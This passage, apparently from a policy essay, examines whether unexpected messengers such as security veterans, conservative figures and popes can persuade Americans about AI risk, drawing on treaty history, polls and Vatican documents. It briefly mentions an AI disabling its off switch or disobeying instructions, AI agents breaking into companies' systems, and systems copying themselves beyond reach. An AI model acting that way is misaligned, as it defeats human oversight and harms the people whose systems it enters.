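Obama's experience was similar. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had passed the Senate unanimously, although it had no inspection system of its own. New START was not much more ambitious, but many Republicans distrusted Obama, who had negotiated it. Senator Jeff Sessions said that someone who believed in "zero nuclear weapons" would not negotiate effectively. Kissinger and Shultz had endorsed the same goal, but Obama's support for it became a reason to doubt him.

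Obama promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal when he submitted the treaty in May 2010, and raised the figure to about $85 billion over ten years that November. Jon Kyl, the senator he had courted most, still refused to support it. Obama found another conservative, Bob Corker, and his staff looked for prominent Republicans outside the Senate. Former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents, including Kissinger and Shultz, published an article supporting the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, and about a third of the Republicans who voted supported it.

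Few of these endorsements can have worked by changing public opinion. In a survey that month, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. The former secretaries were useful because they reassured a few senators, or gave them an excuse to support it.

The histories fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Most Democrats support arms control whoever proposes it, and Republicans have a reason to support a Republican president. A Republican's treaty can therefore win votes from both parties even if his reputation as a hawk reassures nobody. Kreps and colleagues concede that a senator's partisanship looks the same as real concern about a treaty. Relations with Russia had also worsened by 2010. Researchers have used experiments with invented presidents to isolate the effect of a leader's reputation.

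### Reassuring at home, suspicious abroad

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) described an American president to survey participants as either a hawk or a dove, and varied whether he made a conciliatory move toward a foreign rival. Participants responded more favorably to conciliation from a hawk. They had more confidence in the policy and were more likely to see the president as a moderate. The president was fictional, so participants' existing opinions of Nixon or Obama cannot explain these reactions.

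Two later experiments with a very similar design tested how Americans respond when a foreign leader makes a conciliatory move. In the spring of 2021, a total of 4,575 adults read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over the Arctic, set in 2027. The Russian president was known for preferring military solutions in some versions and diplomatic ones in others, and he announced that he was closing some of his Arctic bases. Participants then said whether the United States should close some of its own.

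| Situation in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | How much more support for closing US bases when the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| US stronger | 1 of 7 | 16 points |
| US stronger | 5 of 7 | 12 points |
| Russia stronger | 1 of 9 | Less than 3 points |
| Russia stronger | 7 of 9 | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30 percent of participants wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, compared with about 46 percent if the leader was a dove. Participants were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. The researchers had expected a hawk to close the gap by making a bigger sacrifice, but closing five bases instead of one did not significantly reduce it. The leader's reputation made no clear difference only when Russia kept its advantage even after closing a base, and in that case hardly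 anyone wanted to reciprocate.

The hawk's gesture seems equally out of character to his own citizens and to foreigners, but they explain it differently. His citizens assume that he wants to protect them, so they infer that the policy must be safe, while foreigners suspect a trick. If the same holds for AI, a retired American admiral who calls for a halt might reassure American voters but make Chinese officials suspicious. However, the experiments concerned military bases, and audiences may learn little about what to expect from someone on software from his reputation for being tough on Russia.

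### What security figures have said about AI

Security officials who discuss control of AI often mean control of weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran an early Pentagon AI project, defended Anthropic in early 2026 when the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. He thought such models were not reliable enough. A person can want to keep unreliable machines from controlling weapons without believing that an AI might one day escape everyone's control.

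Kissinger came closer to that fear. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In October 2023, a few weeks before he died at 100, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. Allison had also endorsed the four statesmen's 2008 article, as Shultz and colleagues record. Loss of control was one of several dangers Kissinger and Allison raised. They asked whether machines with superhuman abilities would threaten humanity's dominance, and they also asked about viruses made by small groups and the weakening of nuclear deterrence.

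They recommended that Biden and Xi discuss the danger in person and start working toward limits. They did not propose a ban, and doubted that a great power would give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. This advice was much less surprising than Kissinger's article on nuclear abolition. He had negotiated arms control with Moscow and opened relations with Beijing, so readers would have expected him to recommend talks between great powers. At a summit the following month, Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, but their governments were already preparing for the summit when the article appeared.

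In October 2025, Admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice asked for more by signing the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed "safely and controllably". Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, from 2007 to 2011, and supported New START in that role. Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Because the statement requires agreement that superintelligence can be controlled, they endorsed a position about losing control of AI itself, whatever else worried them. Signing it is the closest any of these security figures has come to what Butler did.

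Some security veterans work for the companies that build AI systems. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and became a member of its safety and security committee. Schmidt has invested in AI and military drones. When people with these ties warn that China is catching up or that hackers could steal a model, listeners may suspect reporting bias, because both warnings can support larger contracts or fewer rules.

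### Is a worried admiral surprising?

Warning about threats is a large part of a security official's job. Butler complained that Cold War planners had reaped "a bitter harvest of worst-case scenarios" that always called for more weapons. If a general says AI is dangerous, people may therefore hear a familiar argument for a bigger budget, and the warning will be weak evidence. Mullen had already stretched the idea of a threat in 2010, when he called the national debt the most significant threat to national security.

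People don't expect a general to call for restraint on a technology that his own side wants. Much of Washington believes the United States must have advanced AI before China does. An officer who shares that concern about China and still wants to halt the most powerful systems resembles the hawk in the model, who would lose from the agreement if it turned out to be unsafe. Mullen fits this description better than Rice. Many Republicans would see her as a Democrat who favors regulation anyway, so her signature would surprise them less, and they would not consider her one of their own.

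The comparison with Butler is weakest on knowledge. Butler had approved the target lists, whereas Mullen left office in 2011, a year before the image-recognition breakthrough that set off the current boom in machine learning. Mullen's career gave him no special insight into whether engineers can control a superintelligent system.

Security veterans know how organizations lose control of dangerous technology. The four statesmen mention that in August 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and nobody knew for 36 hours that the warheads were missing. Miller found that military planners had for decades kept civilian leaders from learning what was in the nuclear war plan. Retired officers can speak from experience about secrecy, false alarms and decisions made in ten minutes, and those problems could arise at an AI company or in a government that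 uses its products. Such expertise would carry weight from any qualified speaker, surprising or not.

Hawks would also want to know what happens if China ignores a ban. The 61 officers of 1996 answered the equivalent question about nuclear weapons by asking for inspections and forcible intervention. The statement Mullen signed is a few lines long and does not cover enforcement. Senators who look to people like him for reassurance would probably want an answer before voting for a treaty.

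Security veterans might also demand something in return for their support, as Nunn and Kyl did, most obviously more money for military AI that falls short of superintelligence. When Obama funded new submarines and refurbished warheads, New START still limited how many warheads the United States could deploy. A similar limit would be harder to set in AI, because the chips, data and researchers that improve a permitted system could also bring a prohibited one closer.

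## Conservative politicians and broadcasters on AI

Conservative broadcasters, activists and politicians speak directly to Republican voters, whereas retired officers and diplomats mostly try to convince other officials. Several of these conservatives have warned about AI for more than a year, though they disagree about what makes it dangerous. Since September 2026 they have had to compete with Donald Trump, who tells the same voters that fear of an AI takeover is a hoax.

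### Josh Hawley changes his answer

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has written the fear of losing control of AI into a bill but has declined to say whether he shares it. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, even death. He warned that genetically "perfect" people might one day rule over everyone else, UnHerd (2025) reported. In *ICYMI* (2025), a summary of the speech, his office emphasized lost jobs, chatbots that harm children and the growing power of a small elite. Hawley wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving trucks and entering into contracts, according to The Daily Signal's *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*. Even a perfectly obedient AI could cause the harms to work, family and power that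 he warned about.

Later that month, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which goes much further. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing the system, and hand over the system's code and training data on request. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would help Congress judge whether such systems could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", and would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

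The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers an AI system that disables its own off switch, but also one that merely disobeys an instruction, such as a customer-service chatbot that gives a refund it was told to refuse. The program would also collect data on damage to labor markets and civil liberties. A senator who cared only about jobs could therefore support the bill, so it is weak evidence of what its sponsors fear most.

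A year later Hawley was more cautious, saying at a hearing on September 30, 2026, that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted companies to pay when their recklessly designed AI agents caused serious damage, for example by shutting down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. He also objected to proposals that would let AI companies help write their own rules and cooperate without fear of antitrust law.

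Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for. It works less well against a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what any company owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Hawley's liability proposal is therefore better suited to harm at a hospital or bank than to the superintelligence in his earlier bill. Campaigners can fairly cite that bill as a Republican's plan for dealing with loss of control, but not as evidence that Hawley expects it.

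### Bannon, Kremer and the defenders of the family

Steve Bannon makes the largest claims. He told Blaze Media, in the same interview where he talked of summoning a demon, that AI was the most important thing ever to happen to the human species. He had been warning Trump's supporters for more than a year that AI could destroy jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also readily tells reporters that data centers are draining the country's aquifers.

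Bannon's interviewer has a stake in the industry, having co-founded a company that builds AI writing tools. He called the water complaint "essentially fake" and said data centers directly used about 0.04 percent of America's fresh water in 2023. A listener who checks the figure and agrees with him may begin to doubt Bannon's other warnings. The interviewer also argued that populists on the right and left talk about water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken a few technology billionaires. If he is right, they would have attacked the companies no matter how safe their AI was.

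Glenn Beck's warnings vary in a similar way. He has spoken plainly about a superintelligence that nobody could control, but has also devoted broadcasts to jobs, China and data centers.

Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve people instead of replacing them. Spitfire News reported that she co-founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Much of her new work is local. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data center planned by CoreWeave, and another organizer at the protest said she was loyal to neither the right nor the left. People can join such a protest over noise or electricity bills without a view on superintelligence.

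The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, cares most about how AI will affect households. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology program, told the 2025 conference that Washington, in making its case for beating China, was asking Americans to give up everything, even a happier future for their children. The institute has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as has the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. Endorsers want independent safety standards and a way for investigators to find out why an AI system caused harm and who was responsible. These measures would help with loss of control over AI, and they would be just as useful after a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice.

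State Republicans have mainly defended states' right to regulate AI. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, later proposed rules on chatbots used by children and on the construction of data centers. Humans First has recruited at a lower level of the party, and its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, is vice chairman of the Republican Party of Sarasota County. Most of these politicians' concerns are constitutional or practical and have little to do with human survival.

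### The letter of May 2026

In May 2026 Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, asking for an executive order that would require companies to submit their most powerful AI systems for government testing and approval before release. About three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The more prominent signatories, named in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, include Bannon, Kremer, Toscano and Ryan Girdusky, who runs a conservative political action committee, but also Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

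Some people on that list are more unexpected messengers than others. A small-town pastor who asks for federal licensing of software would surprise most people. Steinhauser and Van Beek work for organizations that campaign for AI safety, so anyone who knows their jobs would expect them to sign. None of the people The Decoder names held elected office, so none risked losing a seat.

The signatories were mostly worried about what people might do with AI. They wrote that the most powerful systems could, now or soon, help someone design a biological weapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Unlike market manipulation, a biological attack could kill enough people to count as an AI catastrophe. The signatories compared AI to nuclear technology and aviation, where companies already need the government's permission.

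Testing alone would let officials warn the public that a model helps people make pathogens, while an approval requirement would also let them block its release. Axios reported that some members of the administration supported testing, but that even they had backed away from requiring approval. The prevailing view in the White House was that light regulation would help America win the AI race.

The letter gave Trump a way to agree without seeming to adopt a liberal cause. It blamed "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public and described government approval as the kind of strong leadership he had shown throughout his presidency. Conservative prison reformers had reassured legislators in much the same way. Trump had also just returned from China, where he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump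 to test most powerful AI models*.

Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter would move policy by itself. He told WCBM that the coalition might matter more, since it had money and could fund candidates and talk to church groups. At the end of September, Trump and several AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", although the letter's signatories had asked for legal force.

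Some conservatives shared their fears but rejected their solution. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group, agreed that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks were real dangers. But in The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), he argued that requiring federal approval would give officials enormous power over speech and information. He cited the IRS's extra scrutiny of 292 conservative groups and the at least 17 significant errors that investigators found in the FBI's applications to monitor a Trump campaign adviser. Readers persuaded by these examples would resist federal licensing even if Bannon recommended it.

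### The president's hoax

Trump responded to warnings about AI on September 14, 2026, in a series of posts on his social network. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* reports that he also said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

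Other Republican leaders were more careful. Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and suspected a Trojan horse. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as explaining that the president only meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", a much weaker claim than Trump's. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist whose warning had helped start the dispute, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Someone could accept his estimate and still agree with Johnson that it probably won't happen.

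Before Trump's posts, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" in a television appearance, and Senate majority leader John Thune had said in July that a bill he was writing with a Democrat would address them, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. After the posts, congressional Republicans were among those who amplified the president's message, according to Nicastro's (2026) essay in The American Conservative, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* Their main argument was that America had to beat China. Senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both made that argument at Hawley's hearing two weeks later, though Ernst also acknowledged concerns about AI.

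Bannon and Trump disagree about AI risk, so Republican voters can't decide which of them to believe by party alone, and many will trust the president more. But Trump's dismissal is poor evidence that AI is safe. Basu says he has favored rapid AI development from the start, so he would probably have dismissed the warnings whether or not they were right.

When Trump called AI risk a hoax, he also changed what a Republican warning means. Voters who took his posts as the party's position should find a dissenting senator more surprising than they would have in August. They may also be less willing to count that senator as one of their own, so the senator could lose the advantage of shared identity. If voters come to think of AI risk as they think of climate change, the climate experiments will become a better guide to how they respond.

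When Axios asked Bannon about the controversy, he attacked "the Oligarchs", who he said had lied about the dangers and put mankind in jeopardy. Hawley also aimed his criticism at the companies. Because Trump and Vance distrusted the companies' motives too, both men could keep warning about AI without calling the president wrong. But a listener can agree with all of this criticism and conclude, as Vance did, that the companies' own warnings are a trick.

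### Did Republican voters move?

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. In a September poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The next table compares the parties' answers to that question, to one from an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and to two from a 2026 Harris survey for Axios.

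| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% |
| Axios Harris, 2026 | My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
| Axios Harris, 2026 | AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |

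The 22-point gap between the parties on speed is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 350 people from each party, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. But more than half of Republicans chose "too fast" in the month their president called the warnings a hoax. Most Republicans and most Democrats also thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

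Far more Republicans thought AI was moving too fast than saw a high risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and mentioned the Terminator films only afterward. A conservative who warns about extinction has more people to persuade than one who warns about job losses, which people like Theusch already believe are a threat.

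These figures are snapshots, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The closest thing to trend data is the Axios Harris series on companies' reputations. Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and several other companies. For Anthropic, which had quarreled with the administration over military uses of its models, the gap was 1 point.

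Republicans became friendlier to most AI companies than Democrats were, during years when Bannon, Beck and Hawley were attacking those companies. Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some of his supporters. That is consistent with the idea that a party's leader persuades its voters better than its dissenters do. But Democrats were also turning against an industry that had grown close to Trump, and that shift alone could have widened the gap. Opinions of AI companies also don't reveal much about fear of extinction, since a person might admire OpenAI's products and still think its next model could be dangerous.

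The AP Voter Poll surveyed a much larger sample, roughly 100,000 voters in the November midterms. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026), but only about a quarter called AI a crucial factor in their vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress, mainly because voters were angry about prices.

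The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 58 percent of voters in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. Trump carried all three states in 2024, so some of the voters who expected harm must have been Republicans. For example, if Republicans made up 55 percent of Mississippi's voters and two thirds of other voters expected harm, then about 45 percent of Republicans did too. However, voters who considered AI and data centers important were more likely to choose Democrats, so conservative warnings did not give Republican candidates an advantage on the issue.

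Bannon predicted that AI would dominate the 2026 elections. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and Gallup found that they ranked tenth out of eleven issues. But voters passed many local measures restricting data centers, including 21 in Ohio, though they may have been more concerned about land and electricity than about superintelligence.

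A better study would have questioned the same Republicans in August and again in October, but even that could not easily have attributed a change in their concern to any one speaker. Within about a week in September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Trump called the danger a hoax. News that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems was also recent. Coxon's warning, Amodei's call or the break-ins could each have raised concern, and Trump's posts could have offset part of the increase.

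Comparing Beck's listeners with other Republicans would not solve the problem, because people choose what they listen to. Suppose concern rose by 6 points among his listeners and 1 point among other Republicans. Beck might have caused the 5-point difference, or his listeners might follow the news more closely and have heard more about Coxon.

### A surprising remedy

Conservative critics of AI can be seen as unexpected messengers because Republicans generally want less federal regulation, their president is enthusiastic about AI, and their voters had warmed to most AI companies. Even The Washington Stand called the split "surprising". If Republican voters have stopped listening to scientists and safety charities, Bannon or Beck might reach people whom Yoshua Bengio could not.

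But people who follow conservative politics had good reason to expect these warnings. UnHerd describes Hawley as one of the most outspoken critics of large technology companies in Congress. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that he was far from the only speaker to denounce transhumanism at the 2025 conference. A critic in The American Conservative complained that conservatives had long wanted an enemy to replace communism, and that Hawley and others had settled on a fringe idea because it suited right-wing populism. On this view, Hawley would attack Silicon Valley whether or not its systems could escape control, so his attack is little evidence that they can.

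The second view is the more convincing account of what these figures say about technology companies, but it explains the remedy in the May letter less well. Someone who distrusts powerful elites could just as naturally distrust federal regulators too, as Maginnis does. Hostility to Silicon Valley only partly explains why a populist who has spent years attacking Washington asks it to license software. He may have decided that the danger is serious enough to outweigh his distrust of the government. Or he may trust this government because Trump runs it, in which case the request is less surprising than it looks.

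The polls also cast doubt on the idea that Republicans are closed to warnings about AI. Most already want human control of AI and about half want a slower pace, whereas most had rejected climate activists' message before any experiment began. The people who most need persuading are therefore Republican officials and voters who dislike AI but don't fear a catastrophe. Bannon and Kremer might influence the officials by showing that a loyal Trump supporter can ask for regulation, though the president's posts made that harder to show.

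Ted Cruz may be a more informative messenger than any of the populists. In 2025 he led the Senate's effort to stop states from regulating AI, and he has generally favored giving the industry more freedom. If a Republican with that record asked for binding limits because he feared losing control of AI, he would surprise both parties, and a dislike of technology companies could not explain his position. Pointing to a bill on catastrophic risks during a television interview is a much weaker step than asking for binding limits.

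## Popes, bishops and evangelical leaders

Many conservative voters listen to clergy as well as to politicians and broadcasters. A pastor or bishop has no seat in Congress to defend and usually no AI product to sell, so listeners have less reason to suspect their motives. But few clergy know how AI systems work. Most research testing what religious leaders can achieve on technical subjects has focused on climate change, particularly on Pope Francis.

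### Francis and the climate

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching), in June 2015. In it he accepted that people were causing most of the recent warming and called climate change a moral problem. That September he visited the United States and addressed Congress.

Americans became more worried about the climate during those months. In *The Francis Effect*, Edward Maibach and colleagues (2015) compared national surveys from the spring and autumn and found that belief in global warming rose by about 10 points among Catholics. In the autumn, 17 percent of Americans and 35 percent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their own views. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some of these respondents may have moved away from the pope's position. A hot summer, a presidential primary campaign and preparations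 for the Paris climate conference also fell between the two surveys. As with Koop's campaign against smoking, there was no comparison group.

Nan Li and colleagues (2016) studied a shorter period in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* Interviewers telephoned 1,381 adults in the week before the encyclical appeared and 1,374 others about two weeks after. Fewer than a quarter had heard of it, and those who had were no more concerned about climate change overall, but they were more divided. Knowing about the encyclical was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives.

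Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also thought Francis less credible on climate change. Li and colleagues explain this as a response to cross-pressure, the discomfort of belonging to two groups whose leaders disagree. A Catholic Republican could relieve it by changing his mind about the climate or, more easily, by deciding that the pope should stick to religion. However, people who had heard of the encyclical probably followed politics closely, and such people are usually more divided on climate change, so some of the division may have predated the encyclical.

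Asheley Landrum and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters*. They found that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, only an indirect one that depended on how credible they found Francis. People who trusted him may have become more worried, or people who were already becoming worried may have trusted him more because he agreed with them.

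Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment, which provides stronger evidence of cause. In *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, they showed some of their 1,212 American participants a photograph of Francis before asking about the climate. Those who saw the photograph were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and it increased Republicans' sense of personal responsibility more than Democrats'.

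That result seems to contradict the finding about conservative Catholics, but a photograph contains no argument. Republicans who saw it were reminded of morality, or of a religious leader they respected, without reading that their party was wrong. Those who followed the news about the encyclical were told that their party was wrong, often by commentators who disliked the encyclical. A pope may therefore find it easier to make people think of an issue in moral terms than to make them accept his conclusion.

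### An evangelical scientist in the lecture hall

Katharine Hayhoe is a climate scientist as well as an evangelical Christian, which gives her an advantage that Francis lacked. She was one of the three speakers in Goldberg's video campaign in Missouri and Georgia. Two studies have tested the effect of her lectures by surveying evangelical students before and after they heard her explain climate science and a Christian's duty to care for creation.

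Brian Webb and Doug Hayhoe ran the earlier study at a single evangelical college and published it in 2017. With Mark Bloom, they extended it to three evangelical institutions in *Changing evangelical minds on climate change* (2019). Students became more convinced that the climate was changing and more concerned about it, and a recorded lecture seemed to work about as well as one given in person. A campaign could therefore use recordings to reach colleges that its speaker can't visit.

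These results cannot show that her faith made the difference, because no group heard the same lecture from a scientist with no known religion or from a pastor with no scientific training. Students who answer the same questions before and after a lecture can also guess which answers the researchers hope for. One of the researchers, Doug Hayhoe, is the lecturer's father. Harrison and Michelson's experiments on same-sex marriage offer better evidence that clergy can help with a religious audience, because a reverend and an ordinary citizen made the same statement.

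If she persuaded people mainly because of her expertise, the nearest equivalent in AI would be a churchgoing machine-learning researcher rather than a pastor who has read about the subject.

### Two Vatican documents on AI

In January 2025, while Francis was still pope, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. It deals mostly with the difference between human and artificial intelligence, but it also covers work, war and the danger to humanity. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a document with far more authority than a departmental note. He signed *Magnifica humanitas* on May 15, 2026 and presented it ten days later.

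The table sets the note beside the encyclical's main points, as Leo and journalists have summarized them.

| Subject | *Antiqua et nova* | *Magnifica humanitas* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Some researchers fear an "existential risk", which deserves serious attention | People are responsible for guiding, changing and, when necessary, rejecting uses of AI |
| War | No machine should ever choose to kill a person | People must keep effective control over the use of force, and AI must be "disarmed" |
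| Work | AI should assist human judgment, but can also deskill workers and subject them to surveillance | Technology threatens to replace people in many jobs and social roles |
| Regulation | Everyone from families to international bodies should respond at their own level | Governments should regulate AI robustly, and the world needs effective international institutions |

The note discusses existential risk in its passage on war. According to the note, machines that can kill precisely on their own are only a small step from machines that can destroy on a large scale, and some researchers therefore fear for whole regions or for humanity. This is a warning of AI catastrophe, but it attributes the fear to other people and starts from weapons. A superintelligent system that escaped from a company's laboratory would not need to have begun as a weapon. The note mentions superintelligence elsewhere,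 as a prospect that some people predict and others dread or welcome.

These leaders were cautious about regulation. The Vatican wrote that people cannot always predict the effects of AI's uses at the outset, and that society should respond as those effects become clearer. This follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. This approach is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it would be a poor rule for a system that nobody could switch off, because people would learn of the danger too late to act.

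Pope Leo's encyclical is about 42,300 words long in English, according to The New York Times' *Pope Leo warns of risks from AI in impassioned plea*. The newspaper quotes him as saying that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity. He wanted developers to work for the common good instead of profit, the Associated Press reported in *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*.

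### What it means to disarm AI

Leo told the audience at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed" and said he had deliberately chosen a strong word, according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter written by his political supporters. He explained the choice by comparing AI with nuclear energy in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). Conversations with people in the industry had helped convince him. Some of them were "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern, according to St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026).

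Leo XIV (2026) used the word "disarmed" more broadly in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to scientists and church officials on October 30, 2026. He gave the example of a person whose name ends up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and who risks being reduced to a piece of data. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, and that AI must therefore be disarmed. He then urged governments meeting in Geneva that November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

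An AI system is armed, in this sense, when officials let it decide whom to kill, detain or turn away. They can disarm it by taking those decisions back. Meeting Leo's demand would change how armies and border police use AI, but it would not by itself stop a company from training a superintelligent system. Leo did not think disarming AI was enough even for his own purposes. He also wanted people to repair bonds and restore trust, AsiaNews reported in *Leo XIV* (2026).

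People can lose control of AI by handing decisions to it or by building a system that resists them. A general who lets software choose targets could take back control tomorrow, but engineers could not do the same with a system that had copied itself beyond their reach. Most of what Pope Leo says about control concerns the first kind of loss, so campaigners who quote "disarm AI" as support for a ban on superintelligence are stretching the phrase's meaning.

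Leo has come closer at least twice to the engineers' problem of controlling AI. According to TGcom24's *Papa Leone XIV*, he once said the speed of innovation makes people wonder whether they will be able to control these machines, and whether humanity might fall victim to its own inventions. He then mentioned machines that make decisions about human life and companies that governments struggle to control. In the October address, he said that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Advocates of a ban would agree, but so would many executives who intend to build the powerful system and believe they can make it reliable.

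### Scientists and an executive at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers when Leo presented the encyclical on May 25. AsiaNews reported that Olah said pressures in the industry distract people from doing the right thing. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish write in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that he acknowledged that companies like his need moral guidance. Leo thanked him and, in the name of the Church, accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

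Olah's remarks were more unexpected than the pope's. Popes have asked companies to put people before profit since the nineteenth century, but company founders rarely tell an audience that their own industry makes it hard to behave well. Olah's presence also gave Leo some protection against the charge that he knew nothing about AI. But a skeptic could say that Anthropic was using the pope's reputation for its own benefit, and anyone who already believed David Sacks's account of the company's motives could easily have fit the Vatican into it.

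The October address was part of a dialogue that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organized with Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* also lists among the guests Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Valérie Pisano, who runs the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. The guests met the commission that Leo had created in May to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI.

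Russell gave the plainest warning of extinction at the meeting. According to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, he said that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admit that success would probably kill everyone on Earth. Tegmark said that executives expect AI to take the lead and people to lose control of it. Both men were expected messengers, having issued such warnings for years. The pope spoke instead about responsibility, weapons and institutions.

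Leo called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem. He said people already know many of the ethical principles, but nobody has built the international bodies to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about the "development and use" of AI. Including development matters because oversight could then reach a dangerous system before its release. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the commission, wanted to move from ideas to policies and asked, "Who should do what?" Neither man proposed a limit on how capable a system may become.

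Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, has gone further by signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. His signature doesn't commit anyone else in the Church, but it shows that Catholics close to the Vatican can consider its teaching compatible with a ban.

### Is a pope surprising on technology?

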